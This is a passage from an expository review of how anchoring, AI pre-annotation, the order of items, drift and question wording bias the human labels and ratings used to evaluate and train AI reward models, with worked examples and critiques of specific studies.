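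Earlier items can also serve as a standard, but they may push later ratings away from them rather than towards them. In *The Effect of Threshold Priming and Need for Cognition on Relevance Calibration and Assessment* (2013), Scholer and colleagues asked people to judge how relevant a series of documents was to a topic. People who had first seen only irrelevant documents gave the later ones higher scores than people who had first seen relevant ones. A formula that always pulls ratings towards what came first would predict the opposite.

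An anchor may change a rating without changing a decision. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that anchors had a large effect on judgments of risk but none on the choice of treatment. Making doctors accountable for their judgments did not reduce the anchoring. Treatment choices may have stayed the same because most of the altered risk estimates were still on the same side of whatever threshold people used for treatment. If so, asking raters which of two responses is better might protect against some anchors that distort scores out of 10. It would not protect against a suggestion about which response to choose.

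### AI suggestions as anchors

The most important anchors in labelling today are AI suggestions. To save time, developers often have a model label each item first and then ask people to check its labels, which is called pre-annotation. Three recent experiments tested how pre-annotation affects the final labels.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to tag excerpts from recorded community conversations, a task with no single right answer. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from New York discussions about health and vaccination, with 20 possible tags such as "mistrust or skepticism" and five workers per excerpt. A control group worked without AI suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's tags as a plain list, as a list labeled as AI-generated, or as highlighted answers in the form.

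The share of GPT-4's tags that a majority of workers chose was 40% without suggestions and 81–87% with them, depending on the format. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 28–38%, and was highest when the form highlighted the suggested answers.

Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to check against, so their experiment could not measure how often workers accepted a wrong tag. Some of the shift may have been an improvement, because a worker considering 20 tags can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion can serve as a reminder. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence than those without, but they were no faster and did about as well on simple comprehension checks.

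Whether or not the individual tags were right, the assisted labels were a poor test of the model that had suggested them. GPT-4's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and extra tags, was .47 against the majority labels of unaided workers and .79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The assisted labels would also have changed a study's findings. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

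Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what people do when it is clearer what counts as an error. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the figures and put mistakes in some.

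Workers caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers, such as those with two swapped digits, and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules about what counts as a company's emissions. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it cannot show how far the suggestions moved the labels. Some workers might have made the same mistakes without them, especially on the harder tables. Beck and colleagues also do not report whether the suggestions made workers agree more.

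The experiment does show that acceptance depends on effort and attitude. Workers who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. Among the workers who had answered a survey about AI a week or more earlier, those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start trusted the later ones about as much as workers who saw three correct figures. People who treat a suggestion as a hint should trust the source less after it fails, but these workers received no feedback and may not have noticed every failure.

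Suggestions had a milder effect when people had to do more than accept or reject them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 volunteers marked events in ambiguous, surveillance-style videos and said what each event was and whether it was normal. Each volunteer annotated five videos from scratch and five in which a model had already proposed events and labels.

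Assistance cut the average time by 23%. Agreement between volunteers rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The spread of their answers fell by 27% for when an event began and by 42% for when it ended. The variety of labels barely changed. Volunteers left 24% of the proposed events untouched and relabelled about half.

This looks like adjustment from a starting point. Volunteers changed most proposals but deleted none, and the final boundaries were on average little more than a second from the model's. The researchers do not report how close the unaided boundaries were to the same proposals, so we can't tell how much the proposals influenced the volunteers. They also had no correct answers, so they could not count wrong suggestions. With 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of variety in the labels.

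### Is one number enough to describe the pull?

A constant w is a reasonable first approximation for scores on a scale, but it fits the labelling experiments badly. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, suggestions raised GPT-4's F1 score from .20 to .76 for the tag about health education and support. For the tag about life after the pandemic, the score was .81 with or without suggestions. People already agreed with GPT-4 about the second tag, so suggestions could change few of their labels. A constant w would also produce some of this difference, because it moves a verdict in proportion to its distance from the suggestion.

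Beck and colleagues' results are harder to explain that way. Workers accepted 18% of the wrong figures that were misspelled or invented numbers, but 69% of those that broke the reporting rules. If a suggestion pulled every verdict equally, these rates would have been about the same. On one difficult table, 79% of workers rejected a correct suggested figure. Workers evidently checked the figure against the table and went by what they found, even when they misunderstood the rules.

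A better model lets w depend on how certain the rater is. If a rater combines her own impression with the suggestion as two uncertain pieces of evidence, the standard formula is

w = u² / (u² + v²)

where u is the uncertainty of her own impression and v is the uncertainty she attributes to the suggestion. If she is equally unsure of both, w is 0.5. If she is three times as sure of her own impression, w falls to 0.1. This is still a short rule, and it allows for both the difficulty of the item and trust in the source. But someone who wants to predict the verdict must now know or estimate two more things about the rater, and neither appears in an ordinary dataset of labels.

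The data may not even include the suggestion. A reward model trained only on the final labels would then learn a mixture of human judgment and the suggesting model's judgment. Recording the suggestion does not always make it possible to separate the two. If every rater sees the same suggestion for an item, a high rating could reflect either the item or the suggestion. To measure the suggestion's effect, a developer has to show some raters a different suggestion, or none, for the same item.

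Hiring more raters does not remove the bias when they all see the same suggestion. With w at 0.4, a suggestion that is 2 points too high raises the average rating by 0.8 points whether there are three raters or 300. Majority voting can magnify the effect. If each of five raters independently has a 45% chance of choosing a tag, a majority chooses it 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each rater's chance to 70%, a majority chooses it 84% of the time. The raters also agree with one another more often, and because agreement is the usual check on label quality, the labels appear better as the suggestion's influence grows.

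## Do ratings depend on the items that came before?

Most raters judge many items in a row, so even without a suggested score they can compare each item with earlier ones. Those earlier items can affect a rating in several ways. Assimilation is a shift in the rating towards the previous item, and contrast is a shift away from it. Calibration happens over the first few items, while the rater is still learning how good and how bad the items get. Rater drift is a slow change in strictness or consistency over a session or a whole project.

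Suppose a rater would give six essays the scores in the first row of this table if she read each one on its own.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Essay 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read alone | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Assimilation | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Contrast | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Calibration | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Drift | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

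In the assimilation row, each score moves one point towards the score the previous essay deserved, and in the contrast row it moves one point away. In the calibration row, she keeps her early scores near the middle in case more extreme essays follow. In the drift row, she becomes one point stricter after every second essay. Essays 1, 3 and 5 are equally good, but they get 5, 4 and 6 in the contrast row and 5, 4 and 3 in the drift row.

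This kind of drift lowers the score of every essay at a given point in the session by the same amount, so it is a shift. Calibration is an interaction because its effect depends on the essay's quality, lowering the scores of good essays and raising those of bad ones.

Real data rarely include each essay's true quality. Without it, neighbouring scores may be similar because the rater pulls each score toward the previous one, or because similar essays happened to arrive together. To tell which, researchers need a random order or some independent measure of quality.

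### Grades, court decisions and loans

The largest study of order in grading draws on records from Canvas, which universities use to collect and mark assignments. Its grading tool lists students alphabetically by surname unless the grader changes the setting. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) collected about 30 million human-graded records from 144,405 students at a large American public university. They removed attendance marks, pass/fail tasks and other unsuitable assignments, which left about 10 million records.

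They sorted each grader's queue into groups of ten (1st to 10th, 11th to 20th and so on) and fitted a regression:

score = baseline + effect of position group + student and course controls + grader effect + error

Submissions that graders reached later received lower scores and more negative, less polite comments. The controls included students' past grades, their demographic background and how early they had submitted the work.

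However, position in the queue was not random, and a grader who left the most confusing submissions until the end would produce the same pattern. Surnames allow a better comparison because a student's initial should have little to do with how clear an essay is. When graders followed the alphabet, students with the initial A were 8th in the queue on average and those with Z were 40th. Students late in the alphabet got lower scores under this order than similar students whose work was graded in a nearly random order. When some graders worked from Z to A, students early in the alphabet were disadvantaged instead.

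The effect on any one grade is small. The Hechinger Report puts the penalty for surnames from U to Z at about 0.6 points out of 100. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* divides the gap into a 0.3-point gain for surnames from A to E and a 0.3-point loss for surnames late in the alphabet. The effect also depends on the statistical controls, because the U to Z students had the highest average scores before any adjustment. The best evidence that order is responsible is that the penalty reversed when graders worked backward through the alphabet, which differences between students can't easily explain.

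Lower scores late in the queue could mean that graders had become better at spotting mistakes. Pei and colleagues argue that grading got worse, because students whose work was graded later asked more questions and requested more regrades. But they defined a submission's position by when the grader last changed its score. Changing a score after a complaint would therefore move the submission towards the end of the queue, and late positions would be associated with complaints even if the quality of grading never changed. The surname comparison is less exposed to this problem, and it also shows more complaints from students late in the alphabet. But those students also had lower scores, which gave them more reason to complain, so the complaints are weak evidence about accuracy.

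In other settings, coming later helps. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites a study of figure skating in which performing one place later raised a skater's resulting percentile by 2% on average. Judges who expect better performances to follow may hold back their highest scores at the start. A model of human verdicts therefore could not use the same fixed bonus or penalty for position across these settings.

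Other field studies look at the previous decision instead of the position. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Wang and Pananjady describe evidence from courts and loan reviews that each decision is negatively correlated with the ones before it, so an approval makes the next approval less likely. One explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a short run of cases should look balanced, which makes a refusal seem due after several approvals. Studies of hiring similarly report that interviewers who have recently been generous become harsher with the next candidate.

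The gambler's fallacy resembles a contrast effect, in which a strong previous case makes the current one look weaker, but it depends on the previous verdict, even if that case was borderline. The two are hard to separate because strong cases usually win approval. A quota would also produce a negative correlation between successive decisions, since an officer who can approve only ten loans a day has fewer left after each approval. Similar cases that arrive together would make neighbouring decisions more alike, so clustering cannot explain a negative correlation and may hide part of it.

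Assimilation also occurs. Wang and Pananjady cite research on emotion recognition, where the feeling one item evokes can carry over to the judgment of the next.

### Order and drift in annotation

Text annotators work under the same conditions as graders, often with less training and for longer. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' judgments of tweets changed with the order in which they saw the tweets.

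Two recent projects followed the same annotators over weeks or months. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches.

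Longer runs of the same label can be a sign of fatigue, but they can also come from a change in the mix of tweets or in the annotator's standards. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that two of their three annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which they interpret as labelling on autopilot. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches. Chance alone produces runs of about this length. If labels came in random order, an annotator who used positive, negative and neutral equally often would average 1.5 labels per run. With the proportions in the finished dataset, where positive tweets are scarce, the average would be about 1.6. An annotator who called 60% of tweets neutral, 35% negative and 5% positive would average 1.9.

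Annotators also became faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but speed had no clear relation to agreement. The best predictor of agreement was how close together the three people had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The annotators worked further apart in time in the later batches, which coincided with tests and deadlines at their university.

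A gap in time can't cause disagreement by itself, because the software hid each person's labels from the others. It may stand in for changes in mood, attention or standards from day to day. The early working conditions may also have mattered. Three people labelled each of 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they could have been sitting together. If they talked about hard cases, the early agreement was too high and the later fall exaggerates the drift. Consistency changed over the project, but the data don't show whether anyone became stricter or more careless.

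Repeated ratings give a more direct test, because the item stays the same. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, asked three annotators to rate 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. Their new ratings correlated with their old ones at .58 and .42. The two annotators recognised some of the texts but did not remember their earlier scores.

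These low correlations can be explained without any drift in the annotators' standards. Of the 250 texts, 220 were chosen because one annotator's first score had differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points. This selects unusual first scores, and a second rating will tend to be less unusual even if nobody's standards have changed. The two annotators agreed much better the second time, with a correlation of .68, but this doesn't require drift either, since they had already reached .63 on all 1,000 texts. Among the 30 comparison texts, most scores moved by no more than 25 points.

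One of the annotators described a contrast effect in an interview. After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt inclined to look for signs of objectivity and to rate the next text as more objective. Gailit and colleagues presented the texts in random order, so their records could in principle be used to test this impression, but they report it only as an observation.

Some researchers now plan for such effects. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had two annotators mark which uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers annoyed them. Almost none of the uses from 2019 annoyed them, compared with about one in ten from 2026. The researchers drew a second batch mostly from 2026 papers but kept some examples from 2019, because how common a category is in a sample can change how readily annotators apply it.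 Large testing programmes insert essays with known scores into a grader's queue and give feedback when the grader deviates from those scores. Wang and Pananjady consider this effective for people who grade full-time and see a stable mix of essays.

### Subtracting the influence of the previous item

If earlier items affect ratings by a simple rule, an analyst should be able to estimate the rule and reverse it. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, start from the premise that people cannot use a rating scale in an absolute way and rely on reference points from recent experience. The most basic correction of this kind has one added parameter, b:

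rating = quality of this item + b × quality of the previous item + noise

A positive b means assimilation and a negative b means contrast. If b is −0.2, an essay of quality 6 gets 4.4 after an essay of quality 8 and 5.4 after one of quality 3. An analyst who knows b can correct the ratings in order by adding 0.2 times the quality of the preceding essay to each one.

In practice the analyst must estimate both b and the qualities from the same ratings. An error in one essay's estimated quality then affects the correction of the next, but when b is −0.2 only a fifth of the error carries over. The formula also treats the sequential effect as a shift.

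### Rank among the items so far

Wang and Pananjady propose a rule with no added parameters at all. Suppose a rater wants to place each item on a scale from worst to best but has seen only t items, including the current one. If the current item ranks r-th from the bottom, her score is

score = r / (t + 1)

The first item gets 1/2 whatever its quality, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. On average, t items drawn at random divide the range into t + 1 equal gaps, so the r-th lowest should lie about r/(t + 1) of the way up. When items arrive in random order, this estimate of an item's final standing minimises the expected squared error. A rater with no prior knowledge who follows this rule therefore uses the available information correctly, even though her scores depend on order.

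The scores can still put items in the wrong order. Suppose five items arrive with true ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, where 5 is best. The first item gets 1/2. The last is second from the bottom of five and gets 2/6, although it is better than the first. Wang and Pananjady prove that no rule of this general type can avoid such mistakes once there are four items. Their proof compares two sequences:

- If the true ranks arrive as 1, 3, 4, 2, the last item is second from the bottom and better than the first, so second-from-bottom in fourth place must earn more than the first item's score.
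- If they arrive as 4, 1, 2, 3, the last item is third from the bottom and worse than the first, so third-from-bottom in fourth place must earn less than the first item's score.

The first item's score is the same in both sequences, because the rater has seen nothing else yet. An item ranked third from the bottom would then have to get a lower score than one ranked second from the bottom, which contradicts the assumption that better items get higher scores.

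To correct the scores, an algorithm treats each one as the item's rank among the items rated so far. For each item, it finds the rank r for which r/(t + 1) is closest to the score, then inserts the item at that rank in a growing list. In the five-item example, the first four items enter in ascending order. The last item's score of 2/6 places it second from the bottom, so the algorithm inserts it just above the first item and recovers the true order.

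Wang and Pananjady tested the rule on online workers who saw circles one at a time and placed each in one of ten size bands relative to the whole set. In one experiment, 50 workers saw ten circles. Half saw five small circles and then five large ones, while the others saw the five large circles twice. Everyone saw the same last five circles, but scored them 9.0 out of 10 on average after small circles and 6.8 after large ones.

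The rule predicts averages of roughly 8.6 and 6 for those last five circles, which is close for a formula with no adjustable parameters. But it predicts 5.5 for the first five large circles, and workers gave them 7.9. They evidently had some idea of how large a circle could be, perhaps from the shapes in the instructions or the size of the screen.

A second version allows for such knowledge by treating the rater as if she had already seen n₀ other items. It replaces t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1, which adds one parameter, n₀. Larger values of n₀ make the corrections weaker. With n₀ at 5 or 10, the corrected ranking of the ten circles was closer to the truth than the ranking from raw scores.

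Another experiment used the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 from the example above. Of the 50 workers who saw this order, 25 correctly remembered at the end that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that contradicted this memory. The correction did better than the raw scores for every value of n₀ that the researchers tried.

The algorithm did worse in the most ordinary case, in which 240 workers saw five circles in all 120 possible orders. The raw scores already ranked the circles well on average, and the algorithm overcorrected, especially with a small n₀. It had succeeded on sequences that the researchers arranged to produce a strong effect, and they could compare values of n₀ against known answers. A developer with shuffled AI responses has no such answers, so applying the algorithm might make the ranking worse. These results suggest that the rule has the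 right form but that people follow it less strongly than the version with no prior knowledge implies.

### A statistical model of carry-over and practice

A more flexible approach comes from educational testing. A many-facet Rasch model separates the quality of the item from the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the question that the rater answers about it. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add the order of rating to such a model. In outline, it is

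log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = φ × (θ − δ)

Here θ is the item's quality, δ is how hard it is for that item to get a k from that rater on that question, and φ is how sharply the rater distinguishes good items from bad. The dynamic version makes two additions. The first lets a rater's severity towards the current item depend on the quality of the previous one:

severity towards this item = ρ × quality of previous item + deviation specific to this rater and item

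The first addition gives each rater a separate ρ. A positive ρ makes the rater stricter after a good item (contrast), and a negative ρ makes the rater more lenient (assimilation). The second addition lets φ vary over the session along a smooth curve that has ten coefficients and is the same for all raters. For 100 raters, the two additions add 110 parameters, plus one that controls the smoothness of the curve.

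Mignemi and colleagues fitted the model to ratings from 100 people, who each rated about ten odours for pleasantness, warmth, familiarity and edibility. They compared models by WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new ratings (lower is better). Adding the sequence terms lowered WAIC by only 13.8, from 9,659.8 to 9,646.0. Letting each rater deviate on particular odours, and each odour deviate on particular questions, had already lowered it by about 1,500.

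Carry-over was hard to detect in individuals. Some raters had large estimates of the carry-over parameter ρ, but the 95% intervals included zero, which is unsurprising because each person rated only ten odours. The trend shared across raters was clearer. Their ability to tell odours apart rose from 0.86 times its average at the first odour to about 1.10 times near the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. This fits calibration or practice better than fatigue, at least over ten items.

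The second dataset contained five expert raters' scores of 30 dental students on 30 questions. The sequence terms improved WAIC by about 24, compared with about 1,060 for the static deviations, and every interval for ρ included zero. The dataset did not record the order of rating, so the researchers used the order of students in the file. If the raters worked in a different order, the model could not have detected carry-over.

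In simulated data with strong carry-over for some raters, the dynamic model's typical error in estimating quality was 15–19% lower than that of the version without sequence terms. In simulated data with no sequential effects, its error was 2–5% higher. Because that increase is small, the dynamic model is a reasonable precaution when the order of ratings is recorded, but its gains in the two real datasets were modest.

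### Does the past affect every item equally?

In the one-parameter subtraction, the same history shifts the score of every next item in the same way. This is also true of the carry-over term in the dynamic Rasch model, although ρ can differ between raters. Under the rank rule, however, an earlier item raises the score of any later item that is better than it and lowers the score of any that is worse.

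The experiment with all 120 orders supports the rank rule on this point. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, while the largest got higher scores, though with a less steep trend. A shift that depends only on position can't produce both trends, so position and size interact, but a rule with one adjustable number describes the direction of the interaction. The Canvas records also hint that order effects vary by subject. ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment* reports that the alphabetical penalty was largest in the social sciences and humanities and smaller in engineering, science and medicine.

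Whether an effect is the same size for every item can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that accepting one item lowers the log-odds of accepting the next by 0.5, whatever the next item is. An item with a 50% chance of acceptance drops to 38%, but one with a 95% chance drops only to 92%. An analysis of percentages would therefore show an interaction between the previous decision and the current item, even though the effect is constant in log-odds.

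The most explicit test of a constant carry-over used AI judges. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three language models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. As in the court and loan decisions, acceptance was less likely after an acceptance. Their statistical model adds a constant to the log-odds of acceptance after an acceptance, whatever the current proposal. It needed one such constant for Gemini and three for each of the other two judges, to cover the last three verdicts.

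Li and Ding collected 100 new batches from each judge, and the model's 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed frequencies with which one verdict followed another. But those frequencies pool all 30 proposals. If carry-over were strong for borderline proposals and absent for the rest, a larger difference than the log-odds scale implies, the pooled frequencies could still match the model's predictions.

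Even less is certain about human raters, because most datasets contain only one rating of each item by each person. The large rater-by-odour deviations in the Rasch model could be lasting tastes, such as one person's dislike of a certain smell. They could equally be temporary effects that ρ does not capture, since anything that affects all four of a person's answers about one odour would look the same. To tell these apart, researchers would have to have the same person rate the same items again after different preceding items, and compare how much the ratings change across items.

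## Do the wording and format of the question change the labels?

Changing the question can also change a verdict, even when the item and its neighbours stay the same. The best-known example is from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

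Klein and colleagues, who repeated the anchoring questions, also gave this problem to more than 6,000 people. They found a difference in the same direction but about half as large, with an effect size of 0.60 compared with 1.13 in the original. This is a gap of roughly 30 percentage points instead of 50.

A simple rule can produce the reversal if its input includes the wording. Suppose that people count lives saved in one version and lives lost in the other, and that each additional life has less impact than the one before. If the impact of n lives is √n, saving 200 for certain is a gain of 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is an expected gain of 8.2. Losing 400 for certain is a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is an expected loss of 16.3. People would therefore choose the certain option when the text describes lives saved and the gamble when it describes lives lost.

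This is a pure framing effect only if both versions pose the same choice, and even here there is some doubt. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, so a reader could take 200 as a minimum. For that reader, the certain option really is better in the version about survivors. In labelling experiments, it is often hard to tell whether new wording changed a person's answer to the same question or led her to answer a different one.

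### Five versions of a hate-speech task

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a question affect the answers. For example, people respond differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television or if it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts, which is a concern when collecting labels of offensiveness or harm.

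In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested whether the layout of a labelling task has similar effects. They recruited 917 online workers in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every worker read the same definitions and examples, then used one of five versions of the task, assigned at random. Three workers labelled each tweet in each version.

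| Version | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

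The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It also takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common format in practice. Effort may explain the result. A worker who has ticked one box can move on without thinking about the other, but a separate question makes her consider it.

When workers went through all their tweets for one label and then started again for the other, each label was more common in the first round. Fatigue could explain this. Or workers who could answer only the hate-speech question may have used it to mark tweets they found merely offensive. If so, the format made a "yes" mean slightly different things across the five versions.

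Order mattered much less when workers answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next. It made no real difference to the share of tweets labelled offensive and a difference of 1.4 percentage points to the share labelled hate speech. Kern and colleagues found the 1.4-point difference statistically significant, but two sets of 9,000 independent labels would typically differ by about 0.7 points by chance. An earlier experiment by Beck and others (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise, found a much larger gap, with 46.6% of tweets labelled hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

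Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each version. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, with 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They tested every model against labels pooled from all five versions. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on tweets with the label and accuracy on tweets without it) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language, where models trained on the single-screen labels did worst. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

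Models trained on labels from one version were no better at predicting test labels from that version than from the others. If each format had led workers to apply a different rule, and the models had learned those rules, each model should have done better on its own version. This suggests that the format mostly changed how readily and consistently workers applied a label, and had less influence on which tweets they thought worst. The format's effect would then be closer to a shift than an interaction. But 2,250 tweets may be too few for BERT to learn a subtle interaction.

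The format still affected the models' predictions. For offensive language, chance-corrected agreement between the predictions from versions B to E was 0.86 to 0.90, but the single-screen predictions agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. For hate speech, agreement between predictions was 0.75 to 0.84, and no version stood out. The workers' majority labels for hate speech had agreed much less across versions, at 0.48 to 0.60, so training evidently removed some of the noise. Two groups of three workers would disagree on many tweets even with identical screens, but Kern and colleagues did not run any version twice, so the experiment cannot show how much.

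### Scores and direct comparisons

To learn which of two AI responses people prefer, a developer can ask them to score each response or to choose between the two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used both methods on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People scored single responses from 1 to 7. In a separate task, people picked the better of two responses or called them equal.

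The scores and the choices disagreed for 59.4% of the pairs, but most of these disagreements involved ties. In about 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner, as when two responses both score 5 but people prefer one of them in a direct comparison. Scores produced more ties than choices did, which isn't surprising because about 80% of the responses scored above 4, leaving only three possible scores to separate them. Reversals, in which the response with the higher score lost the direct comparison, made up 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both methods named a winner.

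Some of this disagreement would have occurred without a change of format, because people disagree about AI responses anyway. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Counted the same way, the scores and choices in their data show 63.1% agreement (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45% where only one side was a tie). Switching from scores to choices therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching to another person. The examples suggest that different people supplied the scores and the choices, at least for some pairs. If that was true of most pairs, the change of format may have added very little disagreement.

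People may also attend to different qualities when they compare responses than when they score them. In one example, the people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who scored them marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. But the paper's abstract reports the opposite tendency, that dense responses got higher scores and accurate ones won comparisons, so the examples don't establish which task favors dense responses.

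The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on comparisons from GPT-3.5. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Human evaluators then judged these picks against responses from a stronger model, DaVinci-003.

When the evaluators compared responses directly, a randomly selected Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time, a response chosen by the reward model trained on scores won 39.2%, and one chosen by the reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When the evaluators gave scores instead, the two reward models improved the win rate by similar amounts, 5.0 and 4.3 points. Training on comparisons therefore had an advantage only when the evaluators also made comparisons. This result needs repeating, because with 553 instructions the 5.9-point gap between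 the reward models is only about twice its standard error.

Both experiments date from 2023 and used AI models far behind current ones. Apparently nobody has published a direct repeat of either with responses from recent models. In the closest later test, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, then after a two-day break compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities.

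To compare the formats, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's scores into choices for the same 612 pairs. All five experts on a panel agreed in 42.4% of direct comparisons but 28.7% of converted ones. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.37 for direct comparisons and 0.31 for converted scores. Some of the gain could come from familiarity, because the experts always gave scores before making comparisons. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often experts' choices contradicted their own scores, so it is unclear from their experiment how many of the reversals in Bansal and colleagues' data came from the format.

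The experts also used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the proportion of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Direct comparisons avoid this problem, but they can't show whether both paintings are good or both are poor. They also took the experts about 108 hours in total, compared with 7 hours for scoring.

### When the new wording asks something else

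Some researchers deliberately change the question so that people's answers fit the model that will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People learned these rules, then saw pairs of short paths and said which path in each pair they preferred.

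A reward model can explain such choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, but this requires an assumption about what a path's score represents. One assumption is that people add up the points along the path. Another is that they judge it by regret, or how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones.

Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal. On one path, it drives three moves straight towards the goal and has −3 points. On the other, it drives three moves away, collects two coins and has −1 point. The vehicle can still finish with 40 points after the direct path but with at most 36 after the detour, so the detour has a regret of 4. A person who counts the points so far prefers the detour, while one who judges the decisions prefers the direct path.

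Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave three groups of nine people different questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral version.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to make people count points.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to make people minimise regret.

The question about outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect, moving people's choices towards the points rule. The question about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people who answered the neutral question already tended to judge the decisions.

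Another experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge a path by where it left the vehicle as well as by the points collected. It did not move their choices significantly in that direction, but it did move them significantly towards minimising regret. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. With only 9 or 10 people in each group, these experiments could easily have missed modest effects, and a few unusual participants could have produced apparent effects.

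Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained reward models on portions of the data and checked how often the learned reward led to near-optimal driving. In the game without tunnels, it did so more often with either altered question than with the neutral one. With tunnels, the question about where to start helped, but the one about decision-making helped only with larger training sets. The researchers judged these differences from graphs, without a statistical test.

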